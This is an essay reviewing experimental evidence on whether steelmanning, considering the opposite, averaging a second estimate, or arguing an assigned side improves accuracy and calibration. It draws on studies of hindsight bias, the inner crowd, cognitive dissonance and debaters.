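1. Someone asks a person for many reasons why her judgment might be wrong.
2. The first few come easily, but after that she struggles.
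3. She notices the struggle and assumes that if there were many good reasons, she would find them easily.
4. She concludes that there are few, and that she was right all along.

In one of these experiments, psychology students rated their chances of doing well in an exam 28 days away. Students who first listed three ways they might fail were less confident than students who listed nothing, but students who listed twelve were not, because they found it hard to think of that many. Students also found it hard to list twelve reasons why they would succeed, and that difficulty made them less confident.

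Many of the other experiments measured hindsight bias, or the "knew-it-all-along" effect (Roese and Vohs, 2012, *Hindsight Bias*), which is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. In one experiment, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, learned who had won, and explained how the other side could have won. Those who gave a few reasons showed less hindsight bias, but those who gave many showed more than people usually do. In another version, everyone gave five reasons, and those who had to furrow their brows while doing so, which makes a task feel harder, showed more bias.

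The experiments show that the number of reasons someone asks for can change the effect of considering the opposite, but they don't show that long lists damage calibration. Hindsight bias differs from poor calibration, since a person can misremember what she predicted last year and still be right about 80% of the things she believes with 80% confidence today. The exam experiment did measure confidence, but the results as Schwarz and colleagues present them don't show whether the students who expected to do well were the ones who did.

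The experiments themselves also call for caution. Lawrence Sanna, who ran most of them, resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher questioned the data in his work on a different subject, and journals retracted several of his papers. That doesn't make these particular results false, but it makes evidence from other researchers more valuable. Schwarz and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) showed professional market analysts a company's plans and asked for ways the plans might fail. Analysts who gave two became less optimistic about the company, but those who had to give twelve didn't. This supports the claim that asking for too many can cancel the benefit, but not the stronger claim that it leaves people worse off than before.

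The third step is a mistake. Hardly anyone can produce twelve good reasons for anything on the spot, so a person learns almost nothing from failing to reach twelve. If she found four good ones, she should give them their full weight.

Two conditions remove the effect, and one is giving people another explanation for their difficulty. The day before the American presidential election of 2000, Sanna and Schwarz asked people to predict the popular vote. On average, people expected Al Gore to win it by about 5 points, but after he had conceded, they remembered predicting a lead of only 0.6 points. Listing twelve ways Gore could have won did not reduce this hindsight bias. But some people, after listing twelve ways, read that the task was so hard that perhaps only those with a good knowledge of politics could complete it. They could blame their difficulty on ignorance, and no longer took it as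 a sign that Gore couldn't have won. These people had predicted a lead of 4.7 points and remembered predicting 7.5, an error of almost 3 points in the opposite direction from hindsight bias.

Wänke, Bless and Biller (1996) found that people who read somebody else's list of reasons were more convinced by a long list than a short one, unlike the people who had written the lists. This further supports Mill's advice to hear the opposing case from those who believe it. A supporter of the speed limit can give Ruth twelve reasons in a few minutes. Because she doesn't have to think of them herself, she won't mistake the effort of doing so for a sign that they are weak.

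The lists in Koriat's first experiment may have worked partly because they were short. People gave only about three reasons per question across both answers, and never more than four of any one kind. A steelman needs strong reasons but no fixed number of them, so a person working alone can stop when the strong ones run out.

### Rating every possible outcome

Some forecasters divide the whole range of possible outcomes into intervals and ask people to spread 100% probability across them. Because people have to look at every possibility, they should consider alternatives without being told to and notice that their best guess could be wrong. Earlier researchers reported that the method reduces overconfidence.

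In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) expected to find that it does, but mostly found the opposite. In ten experiments with more than 11,000 people, participants predicted things like how many points a football team would score or what percentage of people prefer Christmas to Thanksgiving. Some then assigned a probability to each range of possible answers. Finally, all participants said how confident they were in their original guess.

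In most of the experiments, people who had rated every outcome were slightly more confident than those who hadn't. There was no clear effect in one experiment, and rating the outcomes did not significantly reduce confidence in any. In one of the football experiments, rating the outcomes raised people's estimates of their chance of coming within 5 points of the true score by about 4 percentage points. People in that experiment were already far too confident, since they put that chance at 60.5% but came that close only 37.7% of the time.

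Earlier researchers had instead compared the range of outcomes implied by people's probabilities with the range that other people stated directly, and found that the first was wider. Hu and Simmons found this too. But people may put a few percentage points on an outcome they consider impossible just because the form has a space for it. In two of the experiments, some people first ticked the intervals they thought possible and then assigned probabilities. More than 60% of them gave some probability to an interval they had left unticked.

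People seem to become more confident because they put most of the probability close to their own guess. Someone who has guessed 25% puts most of the probability between 21% and 40%, sees how little is left for everything else, and feels that the guess was good. Ticking the possible intervals without giving them probabilities didn't raise confidence, but lowered it only slightly, and in only one of three experiments. Asking people for their second and third best guesses tended to make them more confident in their first.

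So showing people the alternatives may not reliably reduce overconfidence, and asking people to rate them may increase it. If Ruth wrote down a 5% chance that injuries will fall by a third, she might find the small number reassuring. The students in Hirt and Markman's experiments had the harder task of explaining how another outcome could come about, which a good steelman also requires. A feeble steelman may be more like filling in the form, because it presents the other view in a version that is easy to dismiss.

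Hu and Simmons also asked some people why their confidence had changed after they assigned probabilities. Most of those who had become more confident said that their prediction now seemed more likely or that the alternatives seemed implausible. Many of those who had become less confident said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered before. The questions were exploratory, and only a minority of participants, none recruited as experts, were asked them, but the answers fit the experiments on explanation. People lower their confidence when an alternative starts to seem more likely. This improves their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, only if they had been underestimating that alternative.

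## Effects on the accuracy of estimates

Many disputes involve a quantity, such as how many injuries a speed limit would prevent. Someone who has worked out what the other side would estimate can average that number with her own, and the average may be closer to the truth than either. Psychologists call one person's several guesses at the same quantity an inner crowd, because averaging them works much like averaging many people's guesses.

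### When an average beats the first guess

Suppose the first estimate is too high by e and the second by f, where a negative f means that the second is too low. The average is then off by (e + f)/2. It beats the first estimate if it misses by less than e in either direction:

−e < (e + f)/2 < e, which simplifies to −3e < f < e

The average of two estimates is more accurate than the first if the second falls within what Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call the gain range. Whether the first estimate is too high or too low, a second that errs in the other direction can be almost three times as far off and still help. If the second errs in the same direction, it has to be more accurate than the first.

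Here are two examples in which the true value is 50.

| First guess | Second guess | Second guesses that would help | Average | Error of first guess → error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | Between 30 and 110 | 47.5 | 20 → 2.5 |
| 48 | 80 | Between 48 and 56 | 64 | 2 → 14 |

In each pair, one guess is too low and the other too high, so the two bracket the truth. Bracketing allows errors to cancel, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the first guess. Someone who has guessed 48 is already so close that few second guesses could help her.

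The squared error of the average of two guesses equals the mean of their squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. If the true value is 50, averaging 30 and 65 gives a squared error of 312.5 − 306.25 = 6.25, down from 400 for the first guess alone. Averaging 48 and 80 gives 452 − 256 = 196, up from 4. A second guess therefore improves the estimate only if its distance from the first is large enough to offset any loss of accuracy. A guess from an opposing standpoint may well be both more distant and less accurate.

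### Asking the same person twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) showed that people can improve their estimates by averaging two of their own guesses, without considering another view. They asked eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different answer to each. Among the 255 people who answered again immediately, the average squared error was 555 for first guesses and 508 for the average of the two, so the typical error fell from about 23.6 to 22.5 percentage points. Another 173 people gave their second answers three weeks later, and averaging reduced their squared error more, from 542 to 447.

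*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with Belgian psychology students. Averaging each student's two guesses reduced the squared error from 589 to 541 for the 471 students who answered again at once, and from 517 to 467 for the 140 who waited three weeks. The basic effect therefore looks reliable, but waiting barely increased the improvement over the first guess.

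A common explanation is that people's guesses vary randomly around what they believe overall, so averaging them cancels some of the random error. If so, any exercise that resembles steelmanning has to improve accuracy more than simply asking people to guess again.

### Assuming the first answer was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig thought that people would gain more if their second guess drew on different knowledge. They called their method dialectical bootstrapping, after Hegel's sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. It has four steps before the averaging:

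1. Assume that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that may have been mistaken.
3. Work out whether these reasons suggest that the estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new point of view.

This is a form of considering the opposite, applied to a number.

In the experiment, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then followed the four steps, and the rest simply estimated again. Averaging each student's two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% in the first group and 0.3% in the second. The true date fell between the two guesses 13.6% of the time among students who followed the steps and 7.9% among those who didn't. Of the 50 students who followed the steps, 12 became less accurate. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have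 reduced the error more, by 7.1%.

White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the four steps. Students who simply estimated again had repeated their first answer about 20% of the time, compared with 1% for those who followed the steps. Repeating an answer produces a gain of zero, and Herzog and Hertwig had scored each student by the median of 40 gains. Suppose a student's gains on five dates are −2, 0, 0, 20 and 30 years. The median is zero, although the student has improved a lot overall. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by an average of 5.1 years in both groups.

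Herzog and Hertwig replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013) that they saw no reason to exclude the effect of repeated answers, because the four steps are supposed to overcome people's reluctance to change their minds. But they accepted that the steps' advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. This is a serious concession, since someone who wants better estimates will want them to be better on any reasonable measure.

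*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) reports a later experiment with the same problem. In it, 285 people answered questions about animals, such as how long a giant panda's pregnancy lasts. On average across all participants, those who followed the four steps gained no more accuracy than those who were free to repeat or change their answers. The four steps did better only when the researchers left out the fifth of participants with the largest gains and the fifth with the smallest, as Herzog and Hertwig had done in 2009. Even then, the gain was only about 1.5%.

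Gomilsek and colleagues also counted how many people typically gained or lost accuracy from averaging. Among those who followed the steps, 44% gained and 34% lost. Among those who simply answered again, 15% gained, 4% lost and the rest typically saw no change. Following the steps seems to have made people change more of their answers, for better and for worse.

The third step may be part of the problem. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) imagine a woman whose guesses vary at random around the true answer of 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her first guess is 62%. If she guesses afresh, the average of her two guesses has a 64% chance of being closer to the truth than the first. But if she tries to decide whether 62% was too high or too low, and picks at random because she has no idea, the chance falls to 44%.

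They tested this by asking people to estimate, for example, the percentage of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Everyone guessed twice, but some people had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. In a laboratory experiment with 457 people, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 49.1% of the time for people who had to choose a direction, and 55.2% of the time for those who didn't. Four other experiments found a difference in the same direction, but it was statistically significant in only two of them. People who had to choose were more likely to move further from the middle of the scale, although about three-quarters of first guesses were already too extreme. Choosing a direction did help on questions whose true answers were extreme.

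These people didn't have to give reasons before choosing, so the result doesn't show that the full four steps do harm. But it shows that the direction of a second guess matters as much as its distance from the first. A steelman largely determines that direction, because it points towards the view a person rejects, whether or not that view is closer to the truth.

### A friend who disagrees

Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić reported five experiments with 6,425 adults in the United States and Britain in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* (2022). To get more varied guesses, they asked participants to make an estimate, then make another as someone with whom they often disagreed. The average of these two was more accurate than the average of two guesses made from their own perspective. The imagined disagreement seemed to matter,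 because answering as a friend who usually agreed with them worked no better than guessing again, according to the researchers' summary in Behavioral Scientist, *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*.

This exercise is perspective-taking, and participants didn't have to give any reasons for the friend's answer.

In *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* (2024), Fiechter reanalysed the results and concluded that the benefit was illusory. The original analysis had allowed for some questions being harder than others, but not for the exercise helping more on some questions than on others. Suppose an exercise helps a great deal on two questions out of ten and does nothing for the rest. With enough participants, researchers can be certain that it helps on average across those ten, but to learn whether it will help on other questions, they need to test more questions, not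 more people. When Fiechter allowed the effect to vary between questions, there was no clear overall gain.

That left open whether the exercise was useless or the experiments had too few questions to show a benefit. One of the original experiments had 880 participants but only ten questions. Van de Calseyde and Efendić's next paper, *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025), estimated that this experiment had a 27% chance of detecting a fairly small effect under the stricter analysis.

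### Hard questions and easy ones

The 2025 paper reports three new experiments with 2,884 people in total. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The first two experiments each used 120 questions whose answers were percentages, such as China's share of the world's tea production. To avoid tiring people out, the researchers split the questions into twelve sets of ten and gave each person one set.

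Everyone answered their ten questions twice, but did not know at first that there would be a second round. In the second round, half gave a new guess of their own, which had to differ from their first. The other half pictured a friend who held very different views and often disagreed with them, for example about politics, and answered as that friend would.

The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty, measured by how far off people's first guesses were. They thought of this analysis only after planning the first experiment, but they included it in the published plan for the second. For the third, they picked 15 easy and 15 hard questions from the earlier experiments and fixed their order of difficulty in advance.

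| | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,193 | 1,196 | 495 |
| Pairs of guesses that bracketed the truth: own → friend's | 21% → 36% | 18% → 42% | 22% → 35% |
| Correlation between first and second guesses: own → friend's | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.77 → 0.33 | 0.78 → 0.33 |
| Fall in squared error from averaging: own → friend's | 56.6 → 76.8 | 44.1 → 73.2 | 57.6 → 108.0 |
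| Easiest questions on which the friend's guess worked better | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5 of 15 |
| Hardest questions on which the friend's guess worked better | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 15 |

Answering as the friend clearly produced more varied guesses, and more of them bracketed the truth, but it is uncertain whether this made the averages more accurate overall. In the first experiment, the friend's guess reduced the squared error by about 20 more than a second guess of one's own, with a 95% credible interval from −13 to 52. (Given the data and the statistical model, the true effect has a 95% chance of lying within such an interval.) The interval for the third experiment also included zero, and the interval for the second, from 0.6 to 59, only just excluded it. The friend's guess did better on average in all three experiments, so a modest overall benefit is plausible but not established.

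The evidence for a difference between hard and easy questions is much stronger. In all three experiments, the advantage of the friend's guess grew as the questions became harder, and the credible intervals for this trend excluded zero. On most of the easiest questions, a second guess of one's own worked better. Results for the questions in between were less consistent. In the second experiment, the friend's guess did better on 21 of the 30 moderately easy questions but on only 14 of the 30 moderately hard ones, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

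Most of this follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Averaging in a second guess improves on the first only if the second is in the right direction and differs from the first by less than four times the first's error. Someone who is 40 points off can therefore benefit from almost any guess in the right direction, but someone who is 2 points off needs a second guess within 8 points of her first. Imagining a friend who disagrees tends to produce a very different number even when the first guess was close, and averaging the two can then make the estimate worse.

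Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, found a related limit. Participants briefly saw between 50 and 100 asterisks and estimated how many there were. Without practice, people became more accurate by averaging their own guesses. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, each person's guesses were far more accurate but varied so little that averaging them no longer helped. Averaging across different people still helped.

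### Not knowing which questions are hard

To use these results, a person would need to know which questions are hard for her. Van de Calseyde and Efendić could identify the hard ones because they had the true answers and hundreds of people's guesses, but a person who needs a second guess doesn't know the true answer.

Suppose Ruth thinks the speed limit would cut injuries by 2%, and works out that a well-informed supporter would say 20%. The average is 11%. If the true figure is 9%, averaging reduces her error from 7 points to 2. If it is 3%, averaging increases her error from 1 point to 8. The average is better whenever the true figure is above 6.5%, the midpoint between 2% and 11%. In general, moving halfway towards a second guess helps only if that guess is in the right direction and the first was off by more than a quarter of the distance between them. Ruth can apply this rule without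 knowing the true figure, but she has to judge how wrong she is likely to be, and people often misjudge that.

Van de Calseyde and Efendić suggest that researchers look for signs of difficulty that people could notice in themselves, such as low confidence or taking a long time to answer. But confidence may be a poor guide. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, a laboratory experiment with 90 Japanese students, Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) found no significant relationship between the students' confidence in their first guesses and the accuracy of those guesses.

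Another sign that a question is hard is that people's answers vary widely. Van de Calseyde and Efendić found the same pattern when they measured difficulty by the spread of first guesses, without using the true answer. Ruth could check whether road-safety researchers give very different figures for the effect of such limits. But once she has their figures, she could average them with her own instead of imagining what an opponent would say. Gomilsek and colleagues found that averaging with another person's guess beat averaging with one's own second guess in about 50% of comparisons and lost in about 43%, with the rest tied. This gives some support to Mill's advice to consult real opponents, although the guesses came from other participants, not from people who disagreed.

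### From numbers to convictions

All these experiments asked people to estimate numerical facts, such as how much tea China grows, that few participants probably cared about. On a question they did care about, they might give the other side's number no weight. Averaging also can't settle disputes about values. If Ruth thinks the limit is unfair to drivers and a supporter thinks it is fair, they have no numbers to average.

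Averaging is also less useful for yes-or-no questions. A claim is either true or false, so its ideal probability, given full knowledge, is 100% or 0%. Nobody can guess above 100% or below 0%, so two guesses can never bracket the truth. The average beats the first guess only if the second guess is closer to the truth. The father who is 97% confident about the vaccine, for example, could only lose accuracy by averaging with a lower guess. A similar problem arises when the true answer is a percentage close to 0% or 100%. In a conference poster, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020) reported that answering as the disagreeing friend did much worse on such questions.

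Participants also may not have taken the friend's view at all. Van de Calseyde and Efendić acknowledge that people may simply have given a very different number, which would also have produced more bracketing and lower correlations. They suggest having people name the friend and write out how the friend would reason before giving an estimate. That would be much closer to a steelman, though people would still have to imagine the friend's reasoning correctly.

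Even when averaging two guesses improves accuracy, the second guess is usually no better than the first. In the Belgian replication, first guesses had a squared error of 589, second guesses made immediately afterward had 615, and the average of the two had 541. Students would have become less accurate by replacing their first guesses with their second. Similarly, Ruth might improve her estimate by giving the supporters' figure some weight, even if adopting it outright would make it worse.

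In most of these studies, the researchers did the averaging, and the participants never had to decide what they now believed. Fujisaki and colleagues instead had students make a first guess, make a second using one of three methods, and then give a final answer after seeing both. Students who had followed Herzog and Hertwig's four steps gave final answers that were no more accurate than their first guesses, and the average of their first two guesses wasn't clearly better either. Only students who had estimated what people in general would say gave final answers that were significantly more accurate than their first guesses. Each group had only about 30 students, so the comparison between methods needs repeating.

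Yet students in all three groups were more confident in their final answers than in their first. Among those who followed the four steps, average confidence rose from about 40 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100. Since confidence also rose among students who simply answered again, the four steps may not have caused the increase. Someone who finishes a steelman with her estimate unchanged may likewise feel surer of it just because she has gone over the question several times.

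## Self-persuasion: whether beliefs move towards the truth or towards the side argued

Participants in the experiments on estimates only had to name a second number. Someone who builds a steelman has to argue for a view she rejects, and people who argue for a view tend to believe it a little more afterwards, an effect psychologists call self-persuasion. This shift may mean the exercise is working, since a person who has neglected the other side's reasons should move towards that side once she finds them. But people might move just as far towards a false view as towards a true one.

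### Improvised speeches and a dull hour

In studies published in 1954 and 1956, Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved towards that view, and moved further than those of people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by coming up with new arguments.

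Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, proposed a different explanation. When people say something they don't believe, their statement conflicts with their opinion. Festinger called this conflict cognitive dissonance, and thought people reduce it by changing their opinion to match what they said. A good outside reason for saying it, such as a large payment, leaves less dissonance to reduce, so the theory predicts that people who are paid less will change their minds more.

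Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and another half an hour turning pegs. They then asked some of the students to tell a woman waiting outside that the tasks had been fun, and paid them either $1 or $20. An interviewer later asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't been asked to talk to the woman, −0.05 among those paid $20, and 1.35 among those paid $1.

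Better arguments from the students paid $1 don't seem to explain the result. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and raters who didn't know what each student had earned found the $20 group slightly more persuasive, if anything. But each group had only 20 students, after the researchers discarded 11 others. Seven of those 11 came from the $1 group, including two who told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Leaving out students who resisted may have made the $1 group look easier to persuade than it was.

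Praising a dull task to a stranger has little in common with steelmanning, but the dispute about why it changes the speaker's beliefs is relevant to both. If people come to believe what they argue because they have found good arguments for it, self-persuasion could bring them closer to the truth. If they come to believe it to feel consistent, self-persuasion should work equally well for a bad case.

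### Essays in favour of higher fees

Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of payment. They told some people to write an essay supporting a policy the writers disliked, and asked others to write it while reminding them that they could refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that people who were reminded they could refuse will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that someone made them write it. Writing such an essay resembles the early steps of a steelman.

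In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report by far the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 people recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the design on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. In nearly every laboratory, the disliked policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students had at most five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of it. A control group instead suggested other matters for the university to look into. Most students had already rated the policy at least a week earlier, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

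| | Wrote for the policy, free to refuse | Wrote for the policy, told to | Wrote on other matters, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Final attitude to the policy (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse and wrote for the policy ended up about half a point more favourable to it than the control group. The effect size *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.26 for final attitudes and 0.31 for the change in attitude. Being free to refuse made no significant difference, with a *d* of −0.03 for final attitudes and 0.02 for the change. Two earlier reviews of such experiments had found average effects of 0.51 and 0.81.

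The shift that did occur was modest. After arguing for the policy, students still firmly opposed it, at about 2.6 on a scale where 5 is neutral. The control group also became less opposed, by 0.47 points, so about half of the essay writers' change probably didn't come from arguing for the policy.

Some defenders of the theory think the experiment didn't test it properly. The students who were told to write rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. *From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that essay writers moved towards the policy only if they reported feeling free. A reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), notes that this is only a correlation, since students who hated the policy most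 may have felt less free while writing for it and also been less likely to change their minds. The reply also identifies nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer, but whose results the researchers still interpreted as support for dissonance.

Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. But it removes the main evidence from this kind of experiment that dissonance, rather than the arguments, changes people's minds. The students' reported feelings are inconclusive. Those who wrote for the policy felt more conflicted than the control group, as the theory predicts, but the more conflicted they felt, the less they favoured the policy. Vaidis and colleagues accept that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons, as Janis and King proposed, though they note that this wouldn't require any feeling of conflict.

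### What random assignment can show

Vaidis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the students had moved towards the truth, because whether to raise fees is partly a question of values. On a factual question, if a coin toss decides which side a person argues, the side she gets doesn't depend on which side is right. A shift towards the assigned side therefore can't, in itself, track the truth.

The expected Brier score, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), shows what such a shift costs. Suppose that arguing for a claim raises a person's stated probability *p* by *s* and arguing against it lowers it by *s*, while the share of such claims that are true stays at *q*. If a coin picks the side, the first term becomes, on average,

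½(*p* + *s* − *q*)² + ½(*p* − *s* − *q*)² = (*p* − *q*)² + *s*²

Her expected score is worse by *s*², however well or badly calibrated she was to begin with.

This assumes that people's beliefs move equally far whichever side they argue, which may be wrong for someone who starts out knowing more reasons for one side. Suppose a yes-or-no question has eight independent reasons, four on each side, and each doubles the odds in favour of its side. Someone who knew all eight would be 50% confident in "yes". Anna starts with all four reasons for "yes" and one for "no", while Ben starts with two of each. Each then finds all the remaining reasons for the side they have to argue.

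| | Reasons at first | Confidence in "yes" at first | After arguing for "yes" | After arguing for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 for, 1 against | 89% | 89% | 50% |
| Ben | 2 for, 2 against | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Anna gains a lot from arguing for "no" and loses nothing by arguing for "yes", while Ben ends up too confident whichever side he argues for. In both a group of Annas and a group of Bens, an experimenter would find that those who argued for "yes" ended up more confident in it than those who argued for "no". The experimenter couldn't tell from this difference whether people had corrected a one-sided list or created one.

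When Ruth steelmans, she always argues against her own view, as Anna should, rather than tossing a coin to choose a side. So the random-assignment argument shows that a change of mind after an assigned essay isn't evidence that steelmanning works, but it doesn't show that steelmanning fails.

More detailed results can help tell the two possibilities apart. If arguing mainly fills gaps in people's knowledge, it should change their minds most when they argue against their own view, and people who argued opposite sides should move closer together once they have heard each other's reasons. If arguing mainly pulls people towards whichever side they argue, it should also affect those who had no particular view, and hearing the other side should do little to undo the effect.

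### Debaters who draw their side by lot

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating competitions, two held in person and two online. At such competitions, organisers randomly assign each team to propose or oppose a motion. The teams then have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and debate for about an hour. The experiment included 473 debaters from 58 countries and covered 19 motions, on subjects such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies. Debating an assigned side differs from steelmanning in two important ways, since debaters want to win and many of them are given a side they already agree with.

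Schwardmann and colleagues measured debaters' views in three ways. First, they asked how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would be convenient for one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one question was whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Second, they asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which measures debaters' confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Third, they had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion.

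Future proposers and opposers had the same beliefs about the facts, on average, before they knew the motions or their sides. Their average beliefs diverged during the 15 minutes of preparation.

| Gap between proposers and opposers | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that suit the proposing side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the proposing side's case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
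| Donations, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Before the debate, the gaps in the first two rows were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that the average effect across their three measures was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps partly because journals prefer to publish large effects. Results also varied greatly between motions. On whether to hire private military companies against terrorists, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, but there was no sign of the usual effect on confidence.

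After an hour of argument, the two sides remained about as far apart as before, though debaters could give more arguments for the other side. At the online competitions, the average number rose from 2.8 to 3.5. None of the changes in belief between the two columns is statistically significant, but Schwardmann and colleagues can't rule out a modest change in either direction. Much of the apparent rise in confidence arises because they measured confidence after the debate only at the online competitions, where the gap had been wider from the start. Most of the effect on factual beliefs was still there on the second day of those competitions.

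One would expect this if arguing pulls people towards the side they argue, and it counts against the idea that people only need to hear the missing reasons. But competitive debating may be an unusually bad setting for changing one's mind, because the debaters spent the hour defending their side. Schwardmann and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where people are trying to reach agreement.

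Offering debaters more money for accurate answers did not clearly reduce the gap between the two sides' beliefs. At the online competitions, the prize for a good answer was randomly set at €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that could be due to chance. Debaters with more years of practice than most showed a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were no less biased in their confidence. The judges of the online debates predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and somewhat overestimated the gap in factual beliefs. So people on the debating circuit know that this bias occurs, but the debaters didn't correct for it.

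Part of the reason is a one-sided search for arguments. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the effect on confidence, but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. These estimates hold only if nothing else influenced both the arguments and the beliefs. Even so, they fit the objection that reasons gathered for a fixed conclusion are poor evidence for it. The reasons debaters found still influenced them, even though they knew their side had been assigned at random.

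The same thing seems to happen even to professional lawyers, who are trained to keep their own judgment separate from their client's case. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reported ten experiments with 3,104 people in total. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone was enough to change what they believed about that person's character and guilt. This happened to lawyers as well as novices, and it happened even when the researchers paid people for accurate beliefs.

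### How much accuracy it costs

Unlike most researchers in this field, Schwardmann and colleagues asked questions with known answers, so they could check whether beliefs moved towards the truth. The right answer favoured the proposing side about 47% of the time, so people who moved towards the side they argued moved away from the truth about as often as towards it.

A debater's chance of winning a prize was 1 minus the Brier score of their answer, so it measures accuracy. Judges at the online competitions, who answered the same factual questions without having a side to defend, had a 69.3% chance of winning on average. Debaters averaged 65.6% with the small prize and 65.3% with the large one. Both groups would have done better to answer 50% every time, which guarantees a 75% chance, so they were evidently much too sure about these obscure statistics.

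Having a side to argue probably explains little of why the debaters scored worse than the judges. If proposers and opposers moved equally far, the 7.2-point gap between them means that each side moved about 3.6 points. Random shifts of that size worsen the Brier score by 0.036², or about 0.0013, but the debaters' score was almost 0.04 worse than the judges'. Shifts that varied a lot from person to person would worsen the score more, but they would have to vary enormously to explain the difference. Schwardmann and colleagues didn't assign people at random to judge or debate, so the judges may have known more.

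A pull of 3.6 points would also do little harm to most people who steelman. It would take Ruth from 90% to about 86%. By the midpoint rule for Brier scores, that helps her if fewer than about 88% of the claims she holds at 90% are true, which is often the case for people. The father who is 97% sure about the vaccine would fall to about 93%, which would make him less accurate unless more than about 5% of the claims he holds that firmly are false. These figures assume that convictions move as far as guesses about survey results, which the experiment didn't test. Even when the bias reduces overconfidence, it doesn't help people tell which of their beliefs are wrong.

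### Arguing against one's own view

The debaters' own political views give some evidence for the more hopeful possibility. Just before the debate, debaters whose politics suited a motion gave about 4.6 points more credence to the facts supporting it than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. The political gap in donations also shrank, from 0.38 steps to 0.08. The estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain some of this. But the debate seems to have weakened the debaters' political bias while leaving in place their new bias towards the side they were assigned. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that defending the assigned side kept reinforcing the new bias, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics.

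In *Consider the Opposite*, Budesheim and Lundquist (1999) found a similar pattern in classroom debates. Students who defended a position they already held almost always kept it, while students who argued against their own position were more likely to change their minds. Anna would behave this way, but the same result would appear if everyone simply moved towards the side they argued, since a student who already agrees with that side can't switch to it.

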